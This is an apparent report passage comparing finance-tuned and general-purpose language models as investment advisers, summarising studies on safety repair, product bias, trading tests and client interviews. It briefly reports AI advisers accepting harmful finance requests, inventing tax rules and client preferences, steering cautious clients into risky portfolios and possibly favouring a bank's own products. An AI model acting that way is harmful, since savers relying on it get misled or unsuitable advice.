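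Chhabra and colleagues tried this repair on two published finance-tuned models, using 142 harmful requests about finance. The model built on Gemma 2 9B accepted 72% of them before the repair and 7% after. The one built on Llama 2 7B went from 8.5% to 7%, a difference of two requests. On general harmful requests, the Gemma model went from accepting 21% to accepting none, while the Llama model accepted none even before the repair. The researchers don't give scores for the original untuned models, so their results don't show whether financial tuning caused the 72% rate.

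The repair had little effect on the models' financial knowledge. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.3 percentage points for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama. In a test of long conversations, both finance-tuned models became less than half as likely to keep following an earlier instruction (29% to 13% for Gemma and 14% to 6% for Llama), which could make their advice worse. The medical models improved on the same measure, so the drop may be due to chance. A firm would still need to check this before using the method on a model that gives advice, because a client who says early on that he needs his money in eighteen months expects the model to remember it.

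### Would a bank's model favour the bank's products?

General-purpose models have their own biases towards particular investments. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave seven of them 16,200 requests for recommendations, varying details such as budget, time horizon and risk tolerance. Microsoft was among the top three shares by recommended amount for every model, and Apple was in the top two for six of the seven. Qwen-Plus put 32% of the money it allocated to shares into Apple.

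The researchers measured this concentration with the Gini index:

*G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (nΣxᵢ)*

where *n* is the number of products a model recommended at least once and *xᵢ* is the amount it put into each, sorted from smallest to largest. If three shares receive $10 each and a fourth receives $70, the index is 0.45. If all four receive the same amount, it is zero. The average for shares was 0.95.

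The index exaggerates the problem in one respect, because occasional mentions of many small companies raise the score. A model that recommended only Apple and Microsoft, in equal amounts, would score zero, while one that also occasionally mentioned hundreds of small companies would score close to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 2,961 different shares and still scored 0.91. Some concentration is also reasonable, because Apple and Microsoft make up a large part of the American market. But 32% in Apple is far more than a fund tracking that market would hold, and the savings of anyone who followed the advice would depend heavily on how Apple performed.

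Zhi and colleagues suspect that the models favour companies that appear often in their training text. Prompts asking for fairness or step-by-step reasoning lowered the index by only 0.02 on average. Tuning might do more because it changes the model's weights. A bank could probably reduce the preference for shares in well-known companies by training its model on examples that recommend cheap, diversified funds.

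But a bank's past advice may favour its own funds, and a model tuned on that advice would learn to do the same. Zhi and colleagues also warn that companies might pay for a place in a model's recommendations. None of the seven models they tested was finance-tuned, so their study can't show which effect would be stronger. Hu and colleagues found that an ownership link in the prompt was enough to change the models' choices. A preference added by tuning would be harder for an auditor to find than one in a prompt, because it can't be read directly from the model's billions of weights.

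An auditor could test whether tuning favours the bank's own products by giving the bank's model and its base model the same clients and product list, then comparing how much money each puts into those products and what the client would pay in fees. Mr Chen's choice between a deposit and a government bond would be a good test, because a bank can lend out his deposit but usually earns little from selling him the bond. If the base model recommended the bond and the tuned model recommended the lower-paying deposit, the bank would have to show that something in his circumstances justified the change.

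## Can data and tools do what tuning was meant to do?

A firm can try to improve a general-purpose model's financial advice without retraining it, by putting financial theory, company data, official filings or search results in the prompt. Such information can help a model pick shares, but there is little evidence that it makes advice fit the client better. In one experiment, the models matched human advisers' returns when given company data, but mainly because they put risk-averse clients into riskier portfolios.

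### Theory, company data and human advisers

In *Making GenAI Smarter*, Hornuf, Streich and Töllich (2025) gave seven language models different kinds of financial information and compared the models' recommended portfolios with those of professional advisers. Their registered plan, *Domain-specific knowledge and LLM performance* (2024), describes 12 invented investors, one for each combination of risk tolerance (high or low), interest in sustainable investing (yes or no) and horizon (one, six or twelve months). For each investor, the model divided the money among 13 securities: one American bond fund and 12 American shares, from large companies such as Berkshire Hathaway to small ones such as Sturm Ruger.

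Each model did this under five conditions.

| Condition | Financial information in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None beyond the task itself |
| Theory | A summary of three chapters from a finance textbook |
| Company figures | Six numbers for each share, including its sensitivity to the market, its return over the past year and its earnings relative to its price |
| Company reports | A summary of management's own account of the business in the latest annual filing |
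| Everything | All three kinds of information |

The textbook summary had no effect on the recommendations, probably because the models had already learned the theory in training. This suggests that tuning a model on textbooks and exam questions, as InvestLM's developers did, may also have little effect, although training on hundreds of questions may change a model more than giving it a summary.

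Financial theory may help more when the prompt tells the model how to apply it. An MIT Sloan article on AI financial advice, which quotes Choukhmane, reports that models gave better advice on spending and saving when prompts drew on life-cycle planning and portfolio theory and included realistic assumptions. A model can have learned that people should spread their spending over a lifetime but not apply the idea until a prompt asks for it.

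In the baseline condition, the models' portfolios performed worse than the advisers'. Giving the models information about the companies closed the gap, and the figures affected the recommendations more than the reports did.

Matching these advisers may not be a high standard. The plan was to recruit 100 of them through an online survey platform and have each build all 12 portfolios in 15 to 20 minutes, or about a minute and a half per client. They would earn £3, plus up to £3 more depending on how well their portfolios did after adjusting for risk. An adviser with a real client would take longer and ask more questions.

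### Why the higher return was not better advice

Company information raised returns because the models took more market risk. The risky part of the portfolios did not become more efficient, which means that it earned no more for the risk it carried. The simplest case is a client who puts a share *w* of the money in a risky fund and keeps the rest in cash:

*expected return = r + w(μ − r)*

*volatility = wσ*

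Here *r* is the return on cash, and *μ* and *σ* are the fund's expected return and volatility. Raising *w* increases the return above cash and the volatility in the same proportion, so the Sharpe ratio does not change. The table applies this to portfolio A from the earlier example, which returns 7% with 14% volatility when cash pays 2%.

| | 43% in portfolio A | 80% in portfolio A |
|---|---|---|
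| Expected return | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Volatility | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Utility for a client with γ = 2 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Utility for a client with γ = 6 | 0.031 | 0.022 |

The move from 43% to 80% adds almost two percentage points a year to the expected return. It suits the first client, who doesn't mind risk much. The second client loses nearly all the benefit of investing, since cash alone would give a utility of 0.020. A test that measured only returns would show an improvement for both.

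In the experiment, portfolio risk rose mainly for the risk-averse investors, for whom it was unsuitable. No investor in the registered plan had a horizon longer than a year, and a risk-averse person who needs the money within a year should hold few shares. It is therefore hard to argue that the models' first portfolios were too cautious for these clients. The extra risk presumably paid off because the researchers measured performance over a period when shares did well. In a falling market, the riskier portfolios would have lost more than the first ones.

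The choice of data may have contributed. As planned, every figure and report described one of the 12 companies and none described the bond fund, so the models had more material to justify a share than a bond. If so, a firm could reduce the problem by also supplying data on bonds, deposits and fees. But more facts about investments would not give a model any new information about the client, as was also true of web search in the study by Ross and Lo.

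### Ten months of Spanish shares

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, tested whether official filings help general-purpose models pick shares. Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, published the study, though the views are the authors' own. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and the search-based chatbot Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index from 0 to 1, based on how well each share should do over the next month. They then simulated buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest. Because they collected the predictions as the months went by, look-ahead bias is much less of a concern than in tests on past data.

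The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The simple prompt was a request for scores that didn't specify a method. The structured prompt listed twelve measures, such as the price-earnings ratio and recent news sentiment, and gave a weight for each. In the supervised version, a person reviewed the model's answer to the structured prompt and had the model correct its mistakes.

The simple prompt beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. The structured prompt's margin was 2.2% and the supervised prompt's was 3.0%. Developers tune models partly to give them an analyst's method, and the structured prompt did this without changing their weights. It seems to have worked better than the textbook summary in the other experiment, perhaps because it specified exactly what to calculate.

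Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk tested the effect of adding filings by uploading each company's official disclosures from the previous month, asking for a second score and averaging it with the first. They left out Gemini because its free version couldn't read attachments when the study began. Their main comparison is between three platforms with filings and all four without. The table compares the same three platforms with and without filings, using averages calculated from their published figures.

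| Monthly return above the index | Three platforms, no filings | Three platforms, with filings | Without DeepSeek, no filings | Without DeepSeek, with filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.2% | 1.0% | −0.1% | 1.8% |
| Structured prompt | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Supervised prompt | 3.1% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Filings helped when the prompt was simple, but with the other two prompts they lowered the average return across the three platforms. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk attribute this to DeepSeek, which often failed to read long documents in full. They report that filings improved every overall measure once they excluded DeepSeek. That holds for the average over all three prompts, but the average return with the supervised prompt still fell slightly. With that prompt, Perplexity's return rose from 3.5% to 4.0%, so ChatGPT's must have fallen from 3.0% to about 1.8%.

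The fall may be due more to the averaging than to the filings. The prompt for the filings was simple, with no set method, and nobody checked the answer. Averaging its score with one that a person had already corrected could easily make the result worse. The test period was also very short. Over ten months, the information ratio, the study's measure of return for the risk taken, has a standard error of about 0.3, and most of the changes after adding filings were no larger than that.

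The study's list of errors is more useful for deciding between data and tuning. One model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, for the Spanish travel technology company Amadeus. Others combined a share price from one year with earnings from another. A firm can prevent such mistakes by supplying checked data. Some models also treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign, when it may mean that the share is cheap. Better data won't correct that, but financial tuning or a sentence in the prompt might. Others miscalculated weighted averages, which a calculator would fix more easily than data or tuning.

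The models also improved during the study as their makers released new versions. Without filings, DeepSeek's average return above the index rose from 0.64% a month in the first part of the study to 3.2% in the second. A model tuned from the April version would not have had those gains.

None of this makes the recommendations good advice. The models were told only that the investor wanted to start buying Spanish shares, and a careful adviser would be very unlikely to suggest that a beginner bet against five of them.

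### Giving a model a fund manager's approach

A firm can also use documents to change how a model advises. *Fund2Persona* does this with the public records of 69 American share funds. A language model reads a fund's prospectus and list of holdings, then writes a persona, which is a description of the manager's approach. A second model uses the persona to predict what the manager did next with the ten largest holdings. The first model then revises the persona twice in light of the mistakes. The weights stay the same, and the process costs about eight cents per fund.

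To score the predictions, the researchers had to separate the manager's decisions from movements in price. One fund had 4.1% of its money in the engine maker Cummins. Rising prices alone would have taken this to almost 6%, but the fund later reported 4.3%, so the manager must have sold some of the shares. The finished personas were correct 44% of the time in predicting whether a manager had bought, held or sold, compared with 34% for the same model with no persona. A persona from a randomly chosen fund scored 39%, so about half of the gain came from using any fund manager's persona. Always predicting that the manager had held scored 42%, which is not significantly worse than the personas.

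The researchers then tested the personas as advisers. They built 50 investor profiles from the customer records in *FAR-Trans*, had a language model play each investor, and matched each with a suitable persona. An LLM judge compared the personas' advice with that of other advisers after three and five turns of conversation.

| *Fund2Persona* adviser compared with | Preferred at turn 3 | Preferred at turn 5 |
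|---|---|---|
| A generic adviser | 51% | 69% |
| A deliberately mismatched persona | 82% | 87% |
| A persona from the prospectus alone | 72% | 65% |
| The first draft of the persona | 72% | 70% |

The matched adviser was no better than the generic one after three turns but clearly better after five. The judge may have liked a consistent point of view that showed only as the conversation went on, but the researchers did not test this explanation. The judge also preferred the final version of the persona to the first draft, so revising it did matter.

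Choosing the wrong documents could do more harm than the right ones do good. The researchers don't directly compare the generic adviser with the mismatched persona, but we can estimate the result from the table. If the odds of winning multiply across pairs, as they do in many rating systems, the generic adviser would win about 75% of the time at turn 5. A firm that grounds its adviser in a fund's documents therefore needs a reliable way to match clients with funds.

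It also needs a wide enough choice of personas. All 69 come from managers of share funds, because comparable records for bond and mixed funds were hard to get. One investor in the study had an income profile, held mostly bond-like funds and asked about adding a modest amount of shares. The search found a persona based on a dividend fund, which was a sensible choice among the 69. None of the personas would suit Mr Chen, who is choosing between a deposit and a government bond.

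The evidence for better advice depends on the judgments of GPT-5.4 Mini, which had also written and revised the personas and so might favour ideas it had put in them. The study didn't measure whether the matched adviser recommended a suitable level of risk. It also didn't include a model tuned on the same fund documents, which would have shown whether putting the documents in the prompt works as well as training on them.

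### SuperInvesting against general chatbots

Most investors use finished products that combine a model with search, data and instructions. *Evaluating Financial Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Gulati, Singhania and colleagues, 2026) compared SuperInvesting, a specialised finance product, with GPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity on questions about Indian companies. SuperInvesting came first overall and in four of the five categories, and Perplexity came first in the fifth, the use of recent information. SuperInvesting scored 8.96 out of 10 for factual accuracy and 56.65 out of 70 for completeness.

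The researchers used each product's public version with its default settings, as an ordinary analyst might. This is a reasonable way to choose a product, but it doesn't show why one product won. SuperInvesting might have a better model, better data, better instructions or some financial tuning. The researchers conclude that systems combining structured financial data with reasoning are the most reliable, but they didn't test this by giving the other models the same data or taking it away from SuperInvesting.

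The examples in the paper suggest that access to data explains a good part of the difference. When asked to compare bad loans at two Indian banks in the latest quarter, GPT gave illustrative figures and Claude used an older period. GPT also used hypothetical values when asked to rate the engineering company Larsen & Toubro. These answers might have been much better with the accounts in the prompt. But Perplexity, which had live information, ranked last for valuation and for consistency, so search alone was not enough.

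The scoring raises other doubts. The Larsen & Toubro question asked for a score out of 100 based on three measures, without saying how to convert each measure into points. The five answers ranged from 60 to 87.2, and several were defensible. Refusing to answer earned zero for analysis, which penalised Claude for its caution. But refusing to advise a client is sometimes right, particularly when the model doesn't have current figures.

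The test's independence is hard to judge. Gulati and colleagues list their affiliation as The Future University, and the questions came from specialists in share research. The team also analysed 432 badly rated replies from a commercial financial AI product, which outsiders can rarely obtain. They describe no blind scoring. Someone without a stake in any of the products would need to repeat the comparison before an investor relied on it. Even then, the questions are the kind an analyst would ask, so a high score would be little evidence that a model's advice suits a particular investor.

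### Saturn's 57%

General-purpose chatbots did much worse in a test that the financial technology firm Saturn published in September 2026. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) covers pensions, tax, debt and savings. Saturn asked 18 popular models 121 questions, five times each, and collected almost 11,000 answers, as Professional Adviser reported in *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). On average, the models were wrong 57% of the time, and 88% of the time on harder questions.

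The Chinese news site 金融界, in *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, describes a pension error by Claude Haiku 4.5 that could have cost the user £17,500 in tax. In another test, a model invented a rule that borrowers can stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad. Even the best performer, Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, was wrong 39% of the time. Paid models did better than free ones, and newer models generally beat older ones.

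Saturn has a commercial interest in these results. Saturn's *The State of AI in Advice* describes the company as the AI and data partner of more than 650 advice firms, and such firms compete with free chatbots. Saturn also chose the questions and decided what counted as a mistake, and both choices affect the 57%. The errors are no less real for that, since anyone can check a tax rule. News reports also differ on what the 57% means. According to 金融界, 57% of the answers contained errors, while Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, writes that the models failed to answer correctly in 57% of cases. A long reply with one wrong detail would clearly count under the first description but might not under the second.

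The result is a reason for caution about general-purpose chatbots, but it isn't evidence that finance-tuned ones are better. Saturn's summary gives no score for a finance-tuned model or for Saturn's own product, and either might have done worse. Small models tuned on American filings or Chinese exam questions are unlikely to be accurate about British pension rules.

Retrieval might prevent some of the errors, since some models missed tax changes that were about to take effect. Current rules would not be enough for the harder questions, many of which involve several steps of calculation. Saturn could test how much retrieval helps by asking the same models the same questions with the relevant pages of the tax rules in the prompt.

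### A frontier model with licensed data

Data companies and AI developers are already building products around retrieval. In February, S&P Global (2026) announced an app that lets its customers query its financial data within ChatGPT. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) announced a product that combines the frontier model GPT-6 Astra with built-in data from providers such as PitchBook and Crunchbase. The data covers company accounts, earnings calls, news and private companies. OpenAI stores it on its own systems, and users can trace a figure to its source table or passage.

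OpenAI plans to add its new models to the product as they come out, so the data no longer depends on an ageing base model. Traceable figures also help with errors like those in the Spanish study, because an analyst can see at once that a number belongs to the wrong company or year.

Besides giving its models data, OpenAI plans to train them further to "find, interpret, and use this data", guided by its work with the investment banks Morgan Stanley and Evercore. That training is also financial tuning, so it would produce a tuned frontier model, which is missing from nearly all the comparisons so far.

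The purpose of this tuning is different, though. BloombergGPT's developers put financial facts into the weights, while OpenAI would leave the facts in a database and train the model to look them up and read them correctly. That skill stays useful when share prices change. In *FinToolSyn*, small models learned when to call financial tools, which gives some reason to expect this to work.

Better use of company data would help most with investment banking and share research, the work OpenAI designed the product for. Only eligible financial institutions can get the product. A bank could use it to prepare a recommendation for a saver, but would need another source for facts about the saver, because the product's data describes companies, not clients.

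If the product does give better advice, it will be hard to tell why. A fair test would need four versions of the same model: one with the financial training, one with the data, one with both, and one with neither. OpenAI could run that test itself, but outsiders could not unless OpenAI also offered the model without the financial training.

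## Do the differences show up in real markets and with real clients?

Trading tests have produced one poor result and one very good one for finance-specific models. A large finance-tuned model earned less from shares than any of the 12 general-purpose models it was tested against. But some tiny models trained mainly on financial text predicted share prices better than general-purpose models about 50 times their size. Nearly all the studies with people are about general-purpose models. They suggest that these models can move savers towards diversified funds, and that clients are bad at telling good advice from bad. Nobody appears to have published a field trial of a finance-tuned adviser.

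### Trading one asset at a time

*INVESTORBENCH* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used each of 13 language models to run the same trading program. Only one, Palmyra-Fin-70B from the AI company Writer, was finance-tuned. The program trades a single asset. During a warm-up of two to five months, it receives each day's news and the price movement that followed, and stores what it learned in a memory where older entries gradually fade. In the test that follows, it buys, sells or holds each day without access to future prices.

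The tests covered seven shares from October 2020 to early May 2021, two cryptocurrencies from April to November 2023, and an exchange-traded fund (ETF) from January to September 2020. The table gives total returns for Palmyra-Fin and six of the general-purpose models. The first column averages the published results for the seven shares.

| Model | Seven shares | Bitcoin | Ethereum | ETF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
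| Palmyra-Fin-70B (finance-tuned) | 11.0% | −20.8% | 4.8% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1% | 0.5% | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.6% | 20.4% | −11.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.5% | 22.4% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6% | 20.5% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 14.3% | 4.7% | 12.3% |
| o1-preview | 22.9% | 34.1% | 2.5% | 21.2% |
| Buying and holding | 28.8% | 21.8% | 4.5% | 2.1% |

Model size can't explain Palmyra-Fin's poor result on shares, because Llama 3.1 8B has about a ninth as many parameters and earned more than twice as much. About four-fifths of Palmyra-Fin's shortfall against buying and holding came from two volatile carmakers, Tesla and NIO. Its NIO trades were badly timed rather than cautious. Its returns on NIO were almost as volatile as the share's (70% a year against 74%), but it lost 3% while the share gained 52%.

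Li and colleagues suggest that Palmyra-Fin's training prepared it for other work, such as analysing long financial reports. That would fit the results on other financial tasks, where tuning often helped mainly on tasks similar to the training examples. But Li and colleagues did not test its base model, so tuning could have made it better or worse at trading, or made no difference.

The other tasks make a general weakness less likely. Palmyra-Fin came last on Bitcoin, fifth on Ethereum and first on the ETF, although the paper's discussion credits the proprietary models with the best ETF results. Luck probably explains much of this. A share as volatile as Tesla was in this test (52% a year) has a standard deviation over seven months of about

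*52% × √0.6 ≈ 40%*

so a handful of good or bad days could reorder the models.

Only three of the 13 models clearly beat buying and holding the seven shares. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran longer tests in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, and their results were more discouraging. The strategies run by language models trailed passive investments in rising markets and lost heavily in falling ones.

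The trading program also has no client. Its instructions describe an experienced investor whose risk tolerance changes with recent price movements. An adviser who set Mr Chen's level of risk this way would put more of his apartment money into shares after they had risen, whatever he had said about his plans.

### Remembering the future

Palmyra-Fin's win on the ETF shows why look-ahead bias, where a model has read about the outcome in training, is such a problem. The test included the Covid crash, when the fund fell 36% from its peak, but Palmyra-Fin's largest loss was only 8%.

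A trader could have managed that in early 2020 by taking the first reports of the virus seriously. But Palmyra-Fin came out in 2024, and its training text almost certainly included many accounts of the crash and the recovery. When a headline about a new virus appears in the simulated February, the model may sell because it assessed the risk well or because its training text described the crash that followed. The profit would be the same in either case, but only the ability to assess risk would help an investor in the next crisis.

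Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) point out in *The Memorization Problem* that tests on data from before a model's training cutoff can't distinguish forecasting from recall. But having read about an event doesn't guarantee an advantage. GPT-4 also came out after the crash, yet its largest loss in the same test was 38%, slightly worse than the fund's.

Simple precautions don't solve the problem. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models don't reliably follow instructions to ignore later events, and warn that hiding a company's name can leave enough clues to identify it. Researchers can record predictions before the outcome is known, as in the ten-month test on Spanish shares, but collecting a long record this way takes years. They can also train a model only on text written before the test period. This gives them a long record without the wait,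 but they need a new model for each test period.

### Tiny models that predict share prices

*Re(Visiting) Large Language Models in Finance* (Rahimikia and Drinkall, 2024) is the best market evidence for specialisation. It uses models trained in this way, with separate models for each year from 2007 to 2023, so a test on 2019 prices can use a model trained on no later text. The collection, FinText, contains 68 models, with two sizes and two lengths of training for each of the 17 years. The training text includes news, company filings, transcripts, central bank speeches and major Wikipedia articles.

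The larger specialised models have 125 million parameters. In trading tests, the specialised models beat Meta's LLaMA 1, 2 and 3, which are about 50 times their size, according to the summary of Rahimikia's talk at the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2024).

LeCompte describes Rahimikia and Drinkall's test in *Streamlined, Focused AI and Stock Return Prediction*. Each morning, the model read the Dow Jones news available by nine o'clock and estimated the chance that each company's share price would rise that day. The simulated portfolio then bought the fifth of shares with the highest estimates and bet against the fifth with the lowest. Rahimikia and Drinkall trained the predictions on news from 2013 to 2016 and tested them on news from 2017 to 2023.

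The LLaMA models lost even though any look-ahead bias should have helped them, since they had probably read about much of the test period. It's unclear how much it would have helped, because in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), portfolios from models limited to earlier text performed close to those from models that had also read later text.

The profits depended on small companies and low trading costs. A portfolio with the same amount in every share returned 145% a year before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.45. One that put more money into larger companies returned 37%. After costs, the first portfolio's Sharpe ratio fell to 1.50 and the second's was −0.64, so the second was not worth running.

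This is because the portfolio changes every day. If the returns are compounded, 145% a year is about 0.36% per trading day and 37% is about 0.12%. If replacing the shares cost 0.2% of the portfolio each day, the first version would still earn 0.16% a day, but the second would lose 0.08%. An ordinary saver would probably pay more than that and couldn't easily bet against hundreds of small companies.

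Like BloombergGPT, FinText has no base model, so we can't use it to measure what tuning does. It also differs from LLaMA in design, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of financial text. FinText uses the RoBERTa design, which suits scoring and labelling text but not holding a conversation. It could be used to flag bad news about Mr Chen's bank, but not to find out from him when he needs his money. The developers have withdrawn the models from public release, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

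Other market studies favour general-purpose models. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) found that ChatGPT, which had no direct financial training, could score news headlines in a way that predicted daily share returns. The predictions were strongest for smaller companies and after bad news. A later version of the paper tested GPT-4 on headlines from after its training cutoff, which limits look-ahead bias. It also found that larger models generally predicted better.

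*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) reports on a study co-authored by the accounting professor Xiumin Martin. In it, ChatGPT, a large general-purpose model, predicted returns better than FinBERT, an older and much smaller finance-specific model. A tiny specialised model has, however, beaten medium-sized general-purpose ones, and none of these is a matched comparison.

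### What a profitable trading test can show

Xu and colleagues checked whether 18 studies of language models in trading, including *INVESTORBENCH*, documented six details that a reader needs to know before believing the reported profits. Not every detail applied to every study.

| What the study should document | Studies that did so fully | *INVESTORBENCH* |
|---|---|---|
| When each piece of information became available | 0 of 14 | partly |
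| What the model could already know from training | 0 of 16 | no |
| How the researchers chose the assets | 0 of 14 | partly |
| Trading costs | 0 of 14 | no |
| How they chose the settings, and how much repeat runs varied | 0 of 16 | partly |
| Results for different market periods | 4 or 6 of 14 | yes |

The last row has two figures because the review's text and table disagree. Xu and colleagues chose the studies to illustrate different designs, so the counts don't show how common these gaps are in the field. They also judged only what each study reported, so a study that leaves out trading costs may still describe a profitable strategy.

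Costs can matter even for strategies that trade less often than FinText. When other researchers reproduced a system called TradingAgents on five shares over a year, its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

A less obvious problem is that picking the best of several settings can make a system look skilled when it isn't. Xu and colleagues give the example of a researcher who tests 12 versions of a system by trying four prompts with three memory settings. In a one-year test, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1. If none of the versions had any skill and their results were independent, the best one would still have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 on average. Versions of one system tend to make similar trades, so the figure would be lower, but it could still look like skill. Running the best version five more times wouldn't correct this, because every run would use the same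 year of prices.

Short tests make all these problems worse. Of the ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight ran no continuous test that lasted a full year.

Comparing two models in the same test is more reliable than looking at either one's profits alone, since both face the same prices. But one model may know more about the test period, or may trade more often and so would lose more in practice to trading costs that the test leaves out. Both problems could affect *INVESTORBENCH*. *StockBench* (2025) criticises it for testing one share at a time and using data only up to 2021, though the second criticism is wrong about the cryptocurrency test, which used prices from 2023. *INVESTORBENCH* is decent evidence that financial tuning doesn't guarantee good trading, but it can't show that Palmyra-Fin would do worse than a general-purpose model next year.

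The review excluded models like FinText, which only score text. By the review's criteria, FinText handles its prior knowledge unusually well if the dates on its training text are right, but it is weak on trading costs.

### Learning what a client wants

Takayanagi and colleagues also tested how well a language-model adviser learns what its client wants. Each participant played one of three invented investors. Before discussing any shares, the adviser interviewed the participant, typically for about five minutes, and listed their preferences. A human expert with the same instructions also interviewed some participants. The researchers then compared the adviser's and the expert's lists with the preferences written into each investor's story. Guessing would get about half of these preferences right.

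| Investor | Preferences found by the expert | Preferences found by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Wants growth, likes healthcare companies | 78% | 78% |
| Cautious, wants a regular income | 89% | 82% |
| Takes risks, looks for undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

The adviser did well with the first two investors but did little better than guessing with the third. The expert held only three interviews for each investor, so the expert's figures are rough, but a gap of 36 points is probably real.

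Some of the errors began with the participants. A few confused growth shares, whose profits investors expect to rise quickly, with value shares, which look cheap for what the company already earns. Others contradicted themselves, for example by asking for companies that do well in any economy and also for a sector that suffers in recessions. The adviser then sometimes recorded a preference that the participant never expressed.

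Financial tuning might help with the first kind of error, because a model that knows the terms better could notice the confusion and explain the difference. It is less likely to stop a model from inventing preferences, unless the training examples show an adviser checking its understanding. The adviser in this study was Llama 3.1 8B, which takes little compute to tune, but the study did not include a tuned version.

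These errors affected how closely the participants' rankings of four shares matched the expert's. When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]*

where *n* is the number of shares and *d* is the difference between a share's places in the two rankings. With four shares, swapping the top two gives 0.8 and reversing the whole order gives −1.

When the interview had found more than half of the participant's preferences, the average correlation was 0.48. When it had not, the average was −0.23, well below the 0.11 for an adviser that didn't use the preferences at all. Wrong information about a client therefore seems to be worse than none, but the −0.23 is uncertain because few interviews failed (about a quarter, judging from these averages).

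The participants couldn't tell which adviser was using their preferences. They gave the two similar ratings even for understanding their needs (5.72 out of 7 for the adviser that used the preferences and 5.76 for the one that didn't).

This matters for finance-tuned models because their training can make them sound more expert whether or not their advice improves. If Mr Chen's adviser wrongly recorded that Mr Chen could leave his money invested for ten years, Mr Chen might trust a fluent explanation of long-term investing and miss the mistake.

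### Human advisers and the price of caution

General-purpose models can also be too cautious. Baeckström and Matkovskyy compared recommendations from 190 professional advisers with those of nine language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. Each adviser and model assessed the same ten fictional wealthy clients and chose from seven portfolios with different levels of risk. Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did (King's College London, *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, 2026).

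The most cautious configuration would turn £100,000 into about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation. Clients would get little in return for the lost growth, because the safer portfolios were only slightly less volatile in the long run.

But human advisers charge fees. If the fee reduces the return each year, the final wealth is

*W = £100,000 × (1 + g − f)²⁰*

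where *g* is the yearly return and *f* is the fee. The published figures imply a return of about 4.27% a year for the human recommendations and 3.24% for the most cautious AI configuration. The difference is 1.03 percentage points, which is also the fee at which the two give the same wealth. At a typical fee of 1%, the human adviser's client would have about £190,300, only £1,200 more than the AI's.

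The calculation counts only a human adviser's choice of portfolio. A good adviser may also save a client tax or talk them out of selling in a crash, which could be worth more than 1% in some years. The calculation also uses the AI configuration that produced the least wealth. One configuration of GPT-5.2 recommended about the same mix of portfolios as the advisers, so its clients might expect close to £230,000 with no fee.

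However, a model can recommend the right mix of portfolios overall and still give individual clients the wrong ones. If an adviser recommends a safe portfolio to a nervous client and a risky one to a confident client, a model that swapped the two would have the same mix but give both clients bad advice. Most of the AI configurations responded less than the human advisers to differences between clients.

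The advisers, by contrast, tended to recommend what they would choose for themselves, particularly when they favoured riskier portfolios. The models did not do this when the prompt contained no personal details about the adviser. A firm that tuned a model on its advisers' past recommendations might therefore teach it their personal preferences along with their skill.

Some newer general-purpose models recommended more risk than the advisers did, so these results don't support one conclusion about general-purpose models as a group. The clients in the study were wealthy and were choosing among investment portfolios, whereas Mr Chen has savings he may need soon. A model that seemed too cautious in this study might therefore suit him well.

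### A lifetime of following GPT-5.2

The simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues represents ordinary savers more closely because it starts from requests that people wrote themselves. For each simulated person at each age, the researchers picked a request from someone of similar age, income and employment status, then replaced its figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered each request with no memory of its earlier advice, and its recommendations determined the person's finances the following year.

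The advice would improve on what many people do now. Many of the people surveyed had saved little, whereas almost every simulated person who followed the advice had more than $10,000 by age 30. Nearly all the simulated people also invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds. When people mentioned worries about the economy, GPT-5.2 recommended saving more and holding fewer shares, which is reasonable for someone who might lose their job.

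GPT-5.2 was worse at looking after a portfolio. Suppose a client holds 60% of their money in shares and the rest in bonds. If shares gain 50% and bonds don't move, shares grow to 69% of the total, and the client is taking more risk than they agreed to. An adviser would normally consider selling some shares, but GPT-5.2 largely left such changes uncorrected. It also favoured round numbers and advised retired people to spend too little of their savings.

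The advice depended on who was asking. Average wealth at 60 was about 5% higher in simulations that used only requests from men, only requests from people who scored well on financial knowledge, or only requests from people who had used AI for financial guidance before. GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares to women and to people who knew less about finance, and less saving to people who hadn't used AI for financial guidance. Adding a person's race to the request made almost no difference.

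A more detailed prompt reduced the reliance on round numbers but did not stop the portfolios from drifting. Tuning on examples of regular portfolio reviews might stop the drift. Nobody has tested a finance-tuned model in this simulation, though the method was designed to work with any language model. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results to GPT-5.2, so the main findings don't depend on one model or company.

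### What people did with the advice

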